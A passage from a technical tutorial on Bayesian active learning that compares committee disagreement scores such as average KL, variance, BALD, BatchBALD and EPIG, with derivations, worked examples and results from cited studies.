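When that premise fails, maximum disagreement wastes many labels. Suppose training went wrong for one of four members, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on every input. Every input on which the other three confidently predict "no" then looks like D, and maximum disagreement ranks all of them above inputs like A, where the committee is genuinely split. The labels come back "no", which shows only that one member is broken. If retraining produces another bad member, the waste continues. Average KL reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the dissenter supplies two thirds of D's average score.

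Maximum disagreement also doesn't account for what the outlying member disagrees about. A designer who already knows which reading would be dangerous to miss can score inputs by what they reveal about that reading, as in the hospital example, without pursuing every outlier. The maximum makes more sense when any of the readings could be the dangerous one and the members are reliable.

### Variance and pairwise comparisons

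Average KL is also called the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* of the committee's predictions, the name Nigam uses. Several other scores compare whole predictions in nearly the same way. One is the variance of the members' probabilities, which needs no logarithms and also works for numerical predictions; scikit-activeml uses it for regression. Another is the average KL divergence between two members drawn at random, which doesn't use the consensus.

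| Input | Average KL | Maximum disagreement | Average pairwise KL | Variance of P("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear split) | 0.714 | 0.714 | 1.912 | 0.2025 |
| B (all undecided) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (slight split) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.0025 |
| D (one dissenter) | 0.562 | 1.506 | 1.434 | 0.152 |

Only maximum disagreement changes the order of the four inputs. Variance and average KL can differ when a label is improbable. Two members that give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 to "yes" have the same variance as two that give it 0.01 and 0.11. The average KL of the second pair is five times as large, because one member's probability of "yes" is eleven times the other's. KL is therefore the more sensitive score when the rare label is the one that matters.

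In *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005) compared average KL with the variance divided by the average probability of the rarer label, using 12 datasets with two labels. Their committees had 15 decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the labelled data. They measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities along the whole learning curve. Average KL did significantly better on nine datasets and significantly worse on two, but the differences were small. On eleven of the twelve, it reduced the error by at most about 3% relative to the variance score. With more than two labels, average KL and the mean variance over the labels performed about equally well.

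Whether the learner was meant to classify or to estimate probabilities mattered more. In earlier work, Melville and Raymond Mooney compared average KL with the *margin*, the gap between the two highest consensus probabilities, and found that small margins were generally the better guide for improving classification accuracy. When Melville and colleagues judged the same kind of committee by its probability estimates, average KL did significantly better than margins. This fits Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's argument for hard votes, which holds for learners that use only the most probable label.

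Pairwise KL has a more specialised use. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2002) is about choosing experiments on gene networks, where each experiment returns the state of dozens of variables at once. Average KL cannot exceed $\log_2 k$ bits, so a committee of two scores at most 1 bit however many variables its members dispute. If the network consists of $L$ independent parts, each with its own open question, the committee needs at least $2^L$ members before its average KL adds up correctly over the parts. Pairwise KL adds up correctly with only two members, provided they represent the parts as independent.

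However, pairwise KL no longer measures information. Steck and Jaakkola prove that it equals average KL plus the average divergence in the opposite direction, from the consensus to each member. On input A, these terms are 0.714 and 1.198 bits, which sum to the pairwise KL of 1.912 bits. Pairwise KL is therefore an upper bound on average KL, and the bound is loose when members are very confident. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, their average KL is 0.99 bits and their pairwise KL is 4.97 bits. Their pairwise KL grows without limit as they approach certainty, although a yes-or-no label can provide at most 1 bit. There is therefore little reason to use pairwise KL for single labels.

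### Divergences that resist outliers

Hino and Eguchi (2022) address the problem of the badly trained member in *Active Learning by Query by Committee with Robust Divergences*. They study logistic regression, in which a member computes the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") as a weighted sum of features. A member trained on only a few examples can end up with very large weights, and therefore very large log-odds.

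They use the *influence function*, the rate at which the score changes when a small share of the committee's weight moves to an outlying member. They prove that for KL this rate grows without limit as the outlier becomes more extreme. The rate is bounded for two alternative families of divergence, the β-divergence and the dual γ-power divergence.

The result for KL depends on how they form the consensus. They average the members' log-odds, while McCallum and Nigam averaged the probabilities. Suppose nine members have log-odds of −1, which is a 0.27 probability of "yes", and one has log-odds of 100. Averaging the log-odds gives 9.1, so the consensus probability is 0.9999, far from that of the nine sound members, and the average KL is 7.9 bits. Averaging the probabilities gives a consensus of 0.34 and an average KL of 0.17 bits. Doubling the outlier's log-odds to 200 would more than double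 the average KL under the first method and leave it unchanged under the second. With averaged probabilities, the outlier's influence stays finite as long as the consensus gives every label some probability, but it can be large when the consensus almost rules a label out.

The β-divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_\beta(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\beta(\beta+1)}\sum_y P(y)^{\beta+1} - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y P(y)\,Q(y)^{\beta} + \frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_y Q(y)^{\beta+1}.$$

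The β-divergence approaches the KL divergence as β approaches zero, and larger values of β reduce the effect of extreme predictions. Hino and Eguchi used β = 1 in their experiments. At that value the formula becomes half the squared distance between $P$ and $Q$, and the matching consensus is the ordinary average of the probabilities. For a yes-or-no label, their robust score is therefore the same as the older score, the variance of the members' predictions.

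Hino and Eguchi tested the three divergences on one artificial and six real datasets. The learner started with 100 labelled examples and requested 100 more. Each of the ten committee members trained on a tenth of the labelled data, which was about ten examples at the start. The robust divergences gave lower error in many cases, and KL was unstable in the early rounds, when a bad member is most likely. On the census dataset "adult", however, the β-divergence performed poorly, and its measured influence was as high as KL's. They suggest starting with a robust divergence and switching to KL once there are enough labels to train every member properly, but they leave open when to switch and how to set β.

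## BALD: expected information gain computed from predictions

A learner that ranks inputs by average KL to the consensus assumes that disagreement signals an informative label. Expected information gain measures the information directly, but computing it from its definition requires the entropy over hypotheses now and after each possible label. This is simple arithmetic with four hypotheses, but in a model with thousands of parameters, every parameter setting is a separate hypothesis, and the entropy of the posterior is usually intractable to compute.

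Houlsby and colleagues describe why the entropy of the posterior over a model's parameters is hard to calculate. Dividing the parameter space into a grid takes exponentially more cells as parameters are added, and estimates of entropy from samples tend to be biased. Earlier researchers therefore replaced the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian, and calculated the entropy of that. For models with infinitely many parameters, the entropy over hypotheses is not well defined.

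The definition also requires a new posterior for every combination of input and possible label. With 10,000 inputs in the pool and ten possible labels, the learner would have to calculate 100,000 posteriors to choose one input. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by rewriting expected information gain so that it contains only the entropies of predicted labels. They named the result BALD.

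### From hypotheses to labels

The derivation starts from the definition of expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[h \mid D] - \sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\; H[h \mid D, x, y].$$

Each entropy is an average of logarithms. Choosing an input doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis until the label arrives, so both averages can run over the same pairs of hypothesis and label:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_h \sum_y p(h, y \mid x, D)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h \mid D, x, y)}{p(h \mid D)}.$$

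The fraction is the factor by which a label would multiply the probability of a hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the same factor is a ratio of two predictions:

$$\frac{p(h \mid D, x, y)}{p(h \mid D)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, h)}{p(y \mid x, D)}.$$

On input A, for example, a "yes" raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.25 to 0.475, a factor of 1.9. Hypothesis 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the consensus gives it 0.5, which is also a factor of 1.9. Substituting the ratio of predictions gives

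$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_h p(h \mid D) \sum_y p(y \mid x, h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, h)}{p(y \mid x, D)}.$$

This line is already the average KL to the consensus, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability. Splitting the logarithm turns it into a difference between two entropies:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \sum_h p(h \mid D)\, H[y \mid x, h].$$

Here $H[y \mid x, D]$ is the consensus entropy. The sum is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew the true hypothesis, so it is the label noise that the hypotheses predict. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true.

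The derivation assumes that earlier labels affect the next one only through the hypothesis. A person who gets tired or tries to stay consistent with an earlier answer breaks this assumption.

The two forms agree on the four inputs, apart from rounding. The hypotheses start with 2 bits of entropy. A "yes" on input A changes their probabilities to 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, which have an entropy of 1.286 bits. A "no" swaps the high and low probabilities, so the entropy is the same and the expected gain is 0.714 bits. The calculation from predictions needs no new posterior. The consensus entropy is 1 bit and each hypothesis's prediction has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the difference is again 0.714 bits.

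| Input | Expected entropy over hypotheses after one label | Fall from 2 bits | Consensus entropy | Average member entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear split) | 1.286 | 0.714 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| B (all undecided) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (slight split) | 1.993 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| D (one dissenter) | 1.438 | 0.562 | 0.849 | 0.286 | 0.562 |

When the outcome is a measurement and the noise is the same for every input, the average member entropy is constant, so ranking inputs by consensus entropy alone gives the right order. Houlsby and colleagues trace this method, called maximum entropy sampling, to a 2000 paper by Sebastiani and Wynn. It doesn't carry over to yes-or-no labels, because their noise varies from input to input.

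### Scoring a pool

With a committee of $k$ hypotheses drawn from the posterior, the score is

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} H(P_m).$$

The learner chooses each input as follows:

1. Draw $k$ hypotheses from the current posterior.
2. Record the probability that each member gives to each label, for every input in the pool.
3. Calculate the consensus entropy of each input.
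4. Calculate the entropy of each member's own prediction, average these entropies over the members, and subtract the result from the consensus entropy.
5. Send the input with the largest difference to a person, then update the posterior with the label.

The learner now updates the posterior once per label, however large the pool is. Houlsby and colleagues describe the procedure as query by committee with a probabilistic measure of disagreement in place of votes. It was among the best methods on every dataset they tried.

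If there are few enough hypotheses to list, the learner can use all of them and weight each by its posterior probability, which is how Sporring writes the score. For the second picture in the coin game, the consensus entropy is 0.68 bits and each hypothesis's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.21 bits, which equals the gain calculated from the posteriors.

### Gaussian processes

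Houlsby and colleagues first applied BALD to the Gaussian process, a model with infinitely many parameters. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so the learner is uncertain about the value $f(x)$ at every input. They convert this value to a probability of "yes" with $\Phi$, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A value of 0 gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and a value of 1.64 gives it 0.95.

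Standard methods approximate the posterior for $f(x)$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $H_{\mathrm b}(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no label with probability $p$. The score is then

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) \approx H_{\mathrm b}\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04.$$

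The consensus entropy comes from an exact average of $\Phi$ over the normal distribution. No exact formula exists for the average member entropy, so Houlsby and colleagues replaced the curve of entropy against $f$ with a bell-shaped curve that they could average exactly. The two curves differ by at most about 0.003 bits.

Two inputs with a mean of 0 both have a consensus probability of 0.5. If one has a variance of 4, the functions that fit the data make confident and opposite predictions there, and its score is 0.54 bits. If the other has a variance of 0.1, nearly all of the functions predict a probability close to 0.5, and its score is 0.04 bits.

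The bell-shaped curve lost much less information than the approximation of the posterior. Using a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the information expected from the input their formula chose with that from the best input, which they found by extensive simulation. The curve alone lost 0.16% of the information. A normal approximation fitted by expectation propagation lost about 7%. The Laplace approximation, which needs less computation and fits a normal distribution around the single most probable function, lost about 41%.

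The BALD score also varies smoothly with the input for most practical models. If the learner can construct inputs, as when it chooses the settings of an experiment, it can therefore adjust an input step by step to raise the score instead of picking from a fixed pool.

### Pairwise preferences

People often find it easier to compare two items than to score one. Houlsby and colleagues showed that learning from such comparisons is a special case of the same classification problem. In the model they used, each item has an unknown value $f$, the person perceives each value with some random error, and the person chooses the item that seems better. The probability of preferring $u$ to $v$ is

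$$p(u \succ v \mid f) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(u)-f(v)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\right).$$

Only the difference between the values matters. If $g(u,v) = f(u) - f(v)$ and the units make the denominator equal to 1, the probability is $\Phi(g(u,v))$, exactly as for a yes-or-no label. The pair is the input and the choice is the label. The difference $g$ also follows a Gaussian process, whose covariance comes from the covariance $k$ of the original values:

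$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u_i,v_i),(u_j,v_j)\big) = k(u_i,u_j) + k(v_i,v_j) - k(u_i,v_j) - k(v_i,u_j).$$

Swapping the items in a pair reverses the sign of $g$, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The BALD formula then applies unchanged.

Suppose two items have the same expected value and each value has a variance of 1. If the values are independent, their difference has a variance of 2, and comparing the items should yield 0.41 bits of information. If the items are similar and their values have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is only 0.2 and the score falls to 0.08 bits. The score is also low when one item is the obvious winner. For example, if the values are independent but one item is expected to be better by 4 units, the comparison should yield only 0.04 bits.

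*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses BALD in simulations to choose which comparisons to put to a person whose priorities can conflict, such as saving the most people and saving a relative. In some simulations, the person can also report being undecided. BALD needs no new theory to handle this extra label, because its entropies can be computed over any number of labels.

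### Committees of neural networks

A neural network can have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior over them. The learner has to get varied networks that fit the labelled data some other way. The earliest widely used method was *dropout*, a training technique that temporarily removes random neurons. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction, so that each pass removes different neurons and acts as a different committee member. In 2017 Gal, Riashat Islam and Ghahramani used such committees to choose images with BALD.

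The Galaxy Zoo project was an early large-scale test of this approach. Over 14 months, volunteers had given about 60 million answers to questions about the shapes of 304,122 galaxies. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used those answers to simulate a learner that requests labels only for the galaxies with the highest BALD scores. For some questions, it needed up to 35–60% fewer labelled galaxies than a learner that chose them at random. The researchers set the dropout rate to 0.5 by convention. A higher rate generally makes the network appear more uncertain, so the amount of disagreement in such a committee depends partly on this choice.

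An ensemble takes more compute because the designer trains several networks, each of which starts from a different random point and becomes a committee member. For large language models, it takes less compute to keep the original weights fixed and model uncertainty only in a small *low-rank adapter*, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights during fine-tuning.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of drawing such adapters. A model with eight billion parameters that accepts images and text was given the plot of a function and had to choose its formula from four options. The learner started with ten labelled plots and added ten more in each round, scoring candidates either with BALD, using ten sampled adapters, or with the entropy of a single model's prediction.

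All the committees except the one based on a Laplace approximation ended up giving the correct formulas higher probabilities than the single models did. The researchers suspect that the Laplace approximation suffered from having so few labels. Averaging ten adapters can improve predictions even with the same training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from BALD's choice of plots.

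A still smaller committee varies only the last layer. *BALD-SAM* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) uses one to decide where to click next in an image so that the Segment Anything Model (SAM) can outline an object. SAM stays fixed, and a small network takes its current outline and the earlier clicks and predicts whether each pixel belongs to the object. The network's last layer has 17 parameters, and each committee member is a random draw of them from a normal distribution around their trained values. Each member uses the same parameters for the whole image, but the features they multiply differ from pixel to pixel. The members therefore disagree more in some places than in others, and the next click goes where BALD is highest.

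This method produced better sequences of clicks than human annotators in 8 of the 14 image categories compared, with the label of each click read from the correct outline. Its score is not exactly the expected information gain, because Chowdhury and colleagues use one spread of parameters for predictions and a second spread, tuned to keep the scores from being too uniform, for choosing clicks. A click also changes what SAM receives but doesn't update the 17 parameters, so the learner never uses the information about them that BALD measures. Here the score shows where plausible models disagree.

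### Choosing a batch

Retraining a neural network after every label is slow, and a medical specialist can't wait for it between scans. Most learners therefore request labels for a batch of inputs at once. The simplest way is to take the inputs with the highest BALD scores, which is the same as choosing the batch with the highest total score. If the labels share information, this total counts it more than once.

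Suppose the pool contains a near copy of input A, and each of the four hypotheses makes the same prediction for the copy as for A. The two inputs have the highest scores in the pool, but once the learner has a label for one, a label for the other adds only 0.17 bits. It still adds something because the person might have made a mistake on the first label. The learner would learn more from labels for A and D.

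| Batch | Sum of single scores | Information from both labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and its near copy | 1.427 | 0.880 |
| A and D | 1.276 | 1.114 |

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum with the mutual information between the hypothesis and all the labels in the batch together:

$$\mathrm{BatchBALD}(x_1,\dots,x_b) = H[y_1,\dots,y_b \mid x_1,\dots,x_b, D] - \sum_h p(h \mid D)\sum_{i=1}^{b} H[y_i \mid x_i, h].$$

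The noise can still be added up input by input, because the labels are independent once the hypothesis is known. The joint entropy of the labels accounts for overlap, because it is less than the sum of their separate entropies when one label would make another predictable. For a batch of one, the formula is the same as BALD, and for larger batches the joint score is at most the sum of the BALD scores.

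Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the learner builds the batch one input at a time, adding whichever input raises the joint score most. In the example it takes A and then D. Kirsch and colleagues proved that an input never raises the joint score of a batch by more than it would raise the score of a subset of that batch. This implies, by a known theorem, that the finished batch has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible joint score.

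They demonstrated the problem with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They included each training image three times, adding slight random noise so that the copies were not identical. They started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and added labels in batches of ten, using ten dropout samples as the committee. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores gave worse accuracy than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still worked despite the copies. BALD's performance got worse as they increased the number of copies.

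The ordinary MNIST images include no deliberate copies, but many are similar. The table shows the median number of labelled images needed over six runs, which again used batches of ten, but this time with 100 dropout samples.

| Accuracy | BALD, ten highest scores | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 90 |
| 95% | 250 | 200 |

BatchBALD with batches of ten did almost as well as choosing one image at a time and retraining after each. On a harder collection with 47 kinds of letters and digits, choosing the five images with the highest BALD scores for each batch did no better than choosing at random, and BatchBALD beat both. The benefit was smaller on CINIC-10, a large set of photographs, where reaching 59% accuracy took 1,170 labels with BatchBALD and 1,330 with BALD.

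The joint entropy takes a lot of computation because it covers every combination of labels, and a batch of ten images of digits has ten billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues calculated it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. Each committee member must also be the same network for every input in the batch, which with dropout means removing the same neurons each time. Otherwise the result doesn't account for the links between labels.

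Like average KL, the joint score cannot exceed $\log_2 k$ bits, no matter how large the batch is or how much computing time is available. For ten members, the limit is 3.3 bits.

### Cheaper ways to avoid repeats

The sum of the BALD scores exceeds the joint score by an amount called the *total correlation* of the labels, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Kirsch (2023), in *Speeding Up BatchBALD*, approximated it using only pairs of labels:

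$$\text{2-BALD}(x_1,\dots,x_b) = \sum_i \mathrm{BALD}(x_i) - \sum_{i<j} I(y_i; y_j),$$

where $I(y_i; y_j)$ is the mutual information between two labels. On one graphics card, choosing ten MNIST images took two minutes with this formula and 30 with BatchBALD, and the accuracy was about the same.

Kirsch found that 2-BALD subtracted too much with larger batches, until the scores became negative and the learner selected uninformative images over informative ones. The same problem occurs with four near copies of input A. Their BALD scores add up to 2.85 bits, but each of the six pairs shares 0.55 bits, so 2-BALD gives −0.43 bits. The four labels together provide 0.98 bits.

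Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, independently developed a similar approximation. They also tested *PowerBALD*, an earlier method that doesn't calculate overlap and instead draws inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to $\mathrm{BALD}(x)^\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 1, an input with twice the score is twice as likely to be chosen, and a larger $\alpha$ favours high scores more strongly. Drawing at random keeps near copies from filling a batch, though some can still enter it. On MNIST, PowerBALD did better than BatchBALD, both with dropout and with ensembles of five networks.

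That success may depend on the data. In *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, Hu and Mussmann (2025) compared the methods on 11 tabular, text and image datasets, using a simple classifier on fixed features from large pretrained models. They argue that the right amount of randomness depends on how much the high-scoring inputs overlap, which varies between datasets, and that a learner with a small labeling budget can't use labels to find that amount.

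Their own method uses guessed labels instead. After adding an input to the batch, the learner samples a label for it from the model's predictions, updates the model as if a person had given that label, and scores the remaining inputs again. It does this in ten parallel versions with different guesses, averages the scores, and discards the guesses when the real labels arrive. This avoids computing the joint entropy but requires many small updates.

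Hu and Mussmann combined this method with EPIG, which scores how much a label should reveal about the labels of other inputs rather than about the hypothesis. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives EPIG and BALD from one general formula by changing the quantity whose uncertainty the learner wants to reduce. The table gives the share of evaluations in which each method was the best Bayesian method or statistically indistinguishable from it.

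| Method | Best or tied for best |
|---|---|
| BALD, highest scores | 33% |
| PowerBALD | 51% |
| BatchBALD (batches of ten only) | 51% |
| EPIG, highest scores | 68% |
| EPIG with guessed labels | 99.7% |

BatchBALD has no result for batches of 20 because it did not finish choosing one batch in the time the method with guessed labels took to complete all ten rounds. Correcting for overlap clearly helped BALD. But EPIG without a correction did better than every version of BALD, so part of BALD's disadvantage came from the quantity it measures.

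Another approach that takes little computation is to spread out the candidates before scoring them. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (Jung, Salehi and Schmeink, 2026) first applies K-Centers, which picks inputs far from one another and from those already labelled, and then applies BALD. The combination reached the same accuracy with up to 12% fewer labels and almost halved the computation needed to choose them.

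A correction is most useful early on. As labels accumulate, the remaining hypotheses become more alike and knowing one label helps less in predicting another, so the total correlation shrinks. Kirsch expects the simple sum of BALD scores to become a good approximation then. A learner could therefore start with small, carefully chosen batches and increase their size later.

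## When disagreement and information gain give the same choice

For a single label, BALD is the expected information gain under the committee, so the other scores can be judged against it. Average KL to the consensus always matches it. Vote entropy and consensus entropy match it only under certain conditions, most of which concern label noise. Under some of these conditions, the scores may differ from BALD but rank the inputs in the same order, which is enough unless the learner accepts inputs by comparing their scores to a threshold.

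### Average KL to the consensus

The derivation of BALD passed through average KL, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability. The two scores are also equal for any finite committee, even one that represents the posterior badly. Give member $m$ a weight $w_m$, with the weights adding up to one, and let the consensus be the weighted average $\bar P = \sum_m w_m P_m$. Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

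$$\sum_m w_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, \bar P) = -\sum_m w_m H(P_m) - \sum_y \Big(\sum_m w_m P_m(y)\Big)\log_2 \bar P(y).$$

The sum in brackets is the consensus, so the last term is the consensus entropy, and the right-hand side is BALD. Both scores therefore equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the committee. *Active learning with RESSPECT* (2020) gives this proof for equal weights. *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives it for numerical labels, with integrals over labels instead of sums.

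The equality holds for the average over the members, but not for each member. On input D, the dissenter's KL divergence is 1.506 bits and each of the other three members' is 0.247 bits. BALD subtracts each member's entropy from the consensus entropy, which gives 0.562 bits for each of the four. The four KL divergences also average 0.562 bits.

Werner and Schmidt-Thieme (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement*, compared the terms for a single member, found that they differ, and presented average KL as a new algorithm distinct from BALD. Their version predicts numerical labels and averages the members' predicted curves on a grid. With the same members and numerical integration, it would give every input the same score as the matching version of BALD. In their ranking over four datasets, the two methods came second and third.

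The committee's weights matter. After one "yes" in the coin game, the posterior is 0.9 for "get the coin" and 0.1 for "go right", and a second picture of the same kind has a BALD score of 0.21 bits. A committee with one copy of each hypothesis and equal weights would give that picture an average KL of 0.53 bits, because its weights don't reflect the first label.

The consensus must also be the average of the probabilities. For any other reference distribution $Q$,

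$$\sum_m w_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, Q) = \mathrm{BALD} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P \,\|\, Q),$$

so a different centre can only raise the score. This accounts for the committee with one extreme member in the discussion of Hino and Eguchi's work. Averaging the log-odds gave 7.9 bits, of which 0.17 was information and 7.7 was the distance between the two kinds of average.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) extends the equality to any strictly proper loss, meaning a score for probability forecasts that a forecaster can minimise, on average, only by reporting their true beliefs. Each such loss has its own measure of uncertainty and its own divergence, and the uncertainty of the consensus equals the members' average uncertainty plus their average divergence from the consensus. For the logarithmic loss, the uncertainty is entropy, the divergence is KL divergence,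 and the average divergence from the consensus is BALD.

With squared loss, summed over both labels, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction $p$ is $2p(1-p)$, and the disagreement term is twice the variance of the members' probabilities. On input A, the consensus uncertainty of 0.5 is the sum of 0.095 within the members and 0.405 between them. Paplhám and colleagues explain that, if the committee represents the posterior, BALD is the extra logarithmic loss the learner expects on this input from predicting with the consensus instead of the true hypothesis. Similarly, twice the variance is the expected extra squared loss.

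### Labels without noise

When every member is certain of its label, vote entropy, average KL, consensus entropy and BALD are all equal, for any number of labels. BALD is consensus entropy minus the average of the members' own entropies, which are all zero in this case.

Vote entropy is thus the information gain if we assume the labels have no noise. On input A, this assumption raises the information gain from 0.714 bits to 1 bit. The 0.286-bit difference is the label noise that the members predict.

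Houlsby and colleagues found that consensus entropy did as well as BALD on a noise-free artificial checkerboard dataset and on many of their real datasets. They concluded that those real datasets were mostly free of noise.

### Equal noise at every input

Maximum entropy sampling ranks inputs by consensus entropy alone. For any number of labels, this ranking is the same as BALD's when the average member entropy is the same for every input.

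The condition rarely holds exactly, but a short argument limits the loss when it holds approximately. Suppose the average member entropy lies between $a$ and $b$ bits for every input in the pool. Let $x_1$ have the highest consensus entropy and $x_2$ the highest BALD score. Then

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x_1) \ge \mathrm{CE}(x_1) - b \ge \mathrm{CE}(x_2) - b \ge \mathrm{BALD}(x_2) - (b-a).$$

Choosing by consensus entropy therefore loses at most $b-a$ bits of expected information. If every member gives its preferred answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of at least 0.99, the loss is at most 0.08 bits. In the pool of four inputs, the average member entropy ranges from 0.286 to 1 bit, so the loss is at most 0.714 bits. A learner that broke the three-way tie in consensus entropy by choosing B would lose that much.

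For numerical labels, the variance of the members' predictions can also give the right ranking. If each hypothesis predicts the label with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the hypotheses' predicted values follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, as in a Gaussian process, then

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This rises with $s^2$, so both scores are highest for the same input when $\sigma^2$ is constant. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) points out that they can be highest for different inputs when the predictions have several peaks or the noise varies strongly.

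### Votes with a shared error rate

Vote entropy can survive some noise if labels are yes or no. Suppose every member gives the label it votes for a probability of $1-e$ and the other label a probability of $e$, with the same $e$ below 0.5 for all members and inputs. If a share $F$ of the members vote "yes", the consensus probability of "yes" is $e + F(1-2e)$, and

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H_{\mathrm b}\big(e + F(1-2e)\big) - H_{\mathrm b}(e).$$

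As $F$ approaches one half, so does the consensus probability, and BALD rises. Vote entropy, $H_{\mathrm b}(F)$, also rises, so the two measures rank inputs identically if the error rate is the same for every input. At an error rate of 10%, BALD is 0.531 bits for a two-to-two vote and 0.412 bits for a three-to-one vote. Vote entropy is 1 bit and 0.811 bits, which overstates both information gains but keeps their order. If the error rate differs between inputs, the rankings can differ. A two-to-two vote at an error rate of 30% has a BALD score of only 0.119 bits, lower than that of the three-to-one vote at 10%.

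The guarantee does not hold for three labels, even when all members have the same error rate. Suppose each of eight members gives a probability of 0.6 to the label it votes for and 0.2 to each of the other two.

| Votes | Vote entropy | Consensus | Consensus entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 | 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.522 | 0.151 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 1.061 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.129 |

Vote entropy ranks the second input first, but a label for the first input provides more information. Consensus entropy ranks them correctly because every member has the same entropy, 1.371 bits, on both inputs.

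Noise causes the reversal. If the members were certain, the second input would yield 1.061 bits and the first would yield 1. If errors stay evenly divided between the other two labels, the order switches once the error rate passes about 4%, so the reversal occurs even when members are 95% confident. Vote entropy gives a lone vote a lot of weight because rare outcomes are surprising. When labels are noisy, a label that only one member predicts is quite likely to be a mistake, so observing it is weaker evidence for that member.

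As the noise increases, BALD comes to rank inputs by the chance that two members drawn at random, with replacement, vote differently. That chance is 0.5 for the first input and 0.41 for the second. The variation ratio also orders this pair correctly, at 0.5 against 0.25, but it isn't a safe replacement for BALD. With the same 0.6 and 0.2 probabilities, BALD is 0.151 bits for a committee of ten that splits five, five and zero, and 0.179 bits for one that splits six, two and two. Vote entropy ranks these two splits in the same order as BALD, but the variation ratio reverses them.

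### Members that nearly agree

When the members' probabilities for a yes-or-no label barely differ, BALD is approximately a rescaled variance. Write member $m$'s probability of "yes" as $p + \delta_m$, where $p$ is the consensus. For small $\delta_m$, the KL divergence from the member to the consensus is about $\delta_m^2 / (2p(1-p)\ln 2)$ bits. Averaging over the members turns $\delta_m^2$ into the variance:

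$$\mathrm{BALD} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P_m(\text{yes}))}{2p(1-p)\ln 2}.$$

On input C, the variance is 0.0025 and $p$ is 0.5, so the approximation gives 0.00721 bits. The exact value is 0.00723 bits. On input A, where the members' predictions are far apart, the approximation gives 0.584 bits and the exact value is 0.714 bits.

The approximation is accurate only when the differences between members are small relative to the probability of the rarer label. Two members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.11 differ by only ten percentage points, but the approximation gives 0.032 bits when BALD is 0.037 bits. For differences of any size, BALD is at least $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9, times the variance, by Pinsker's inequality.

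The formula helps explain why Melville and colleagues found little difference between average KL and their variance score. They divided the variance by the average probability of the rarer label, which is close to dividing by $p(1-p)$ when that label is rare. Without this division, variance ranks inputs in the same order as BALD only when the members nearly agree and the consensus is about equally uncertain on each input.

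### Box and Hill's upper bound

Average pairwise KL equals average KL plus a term that is never negative, so it is also an upper bound on BALD:

$$\mathrm{BALD} \le \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, P_j).$$

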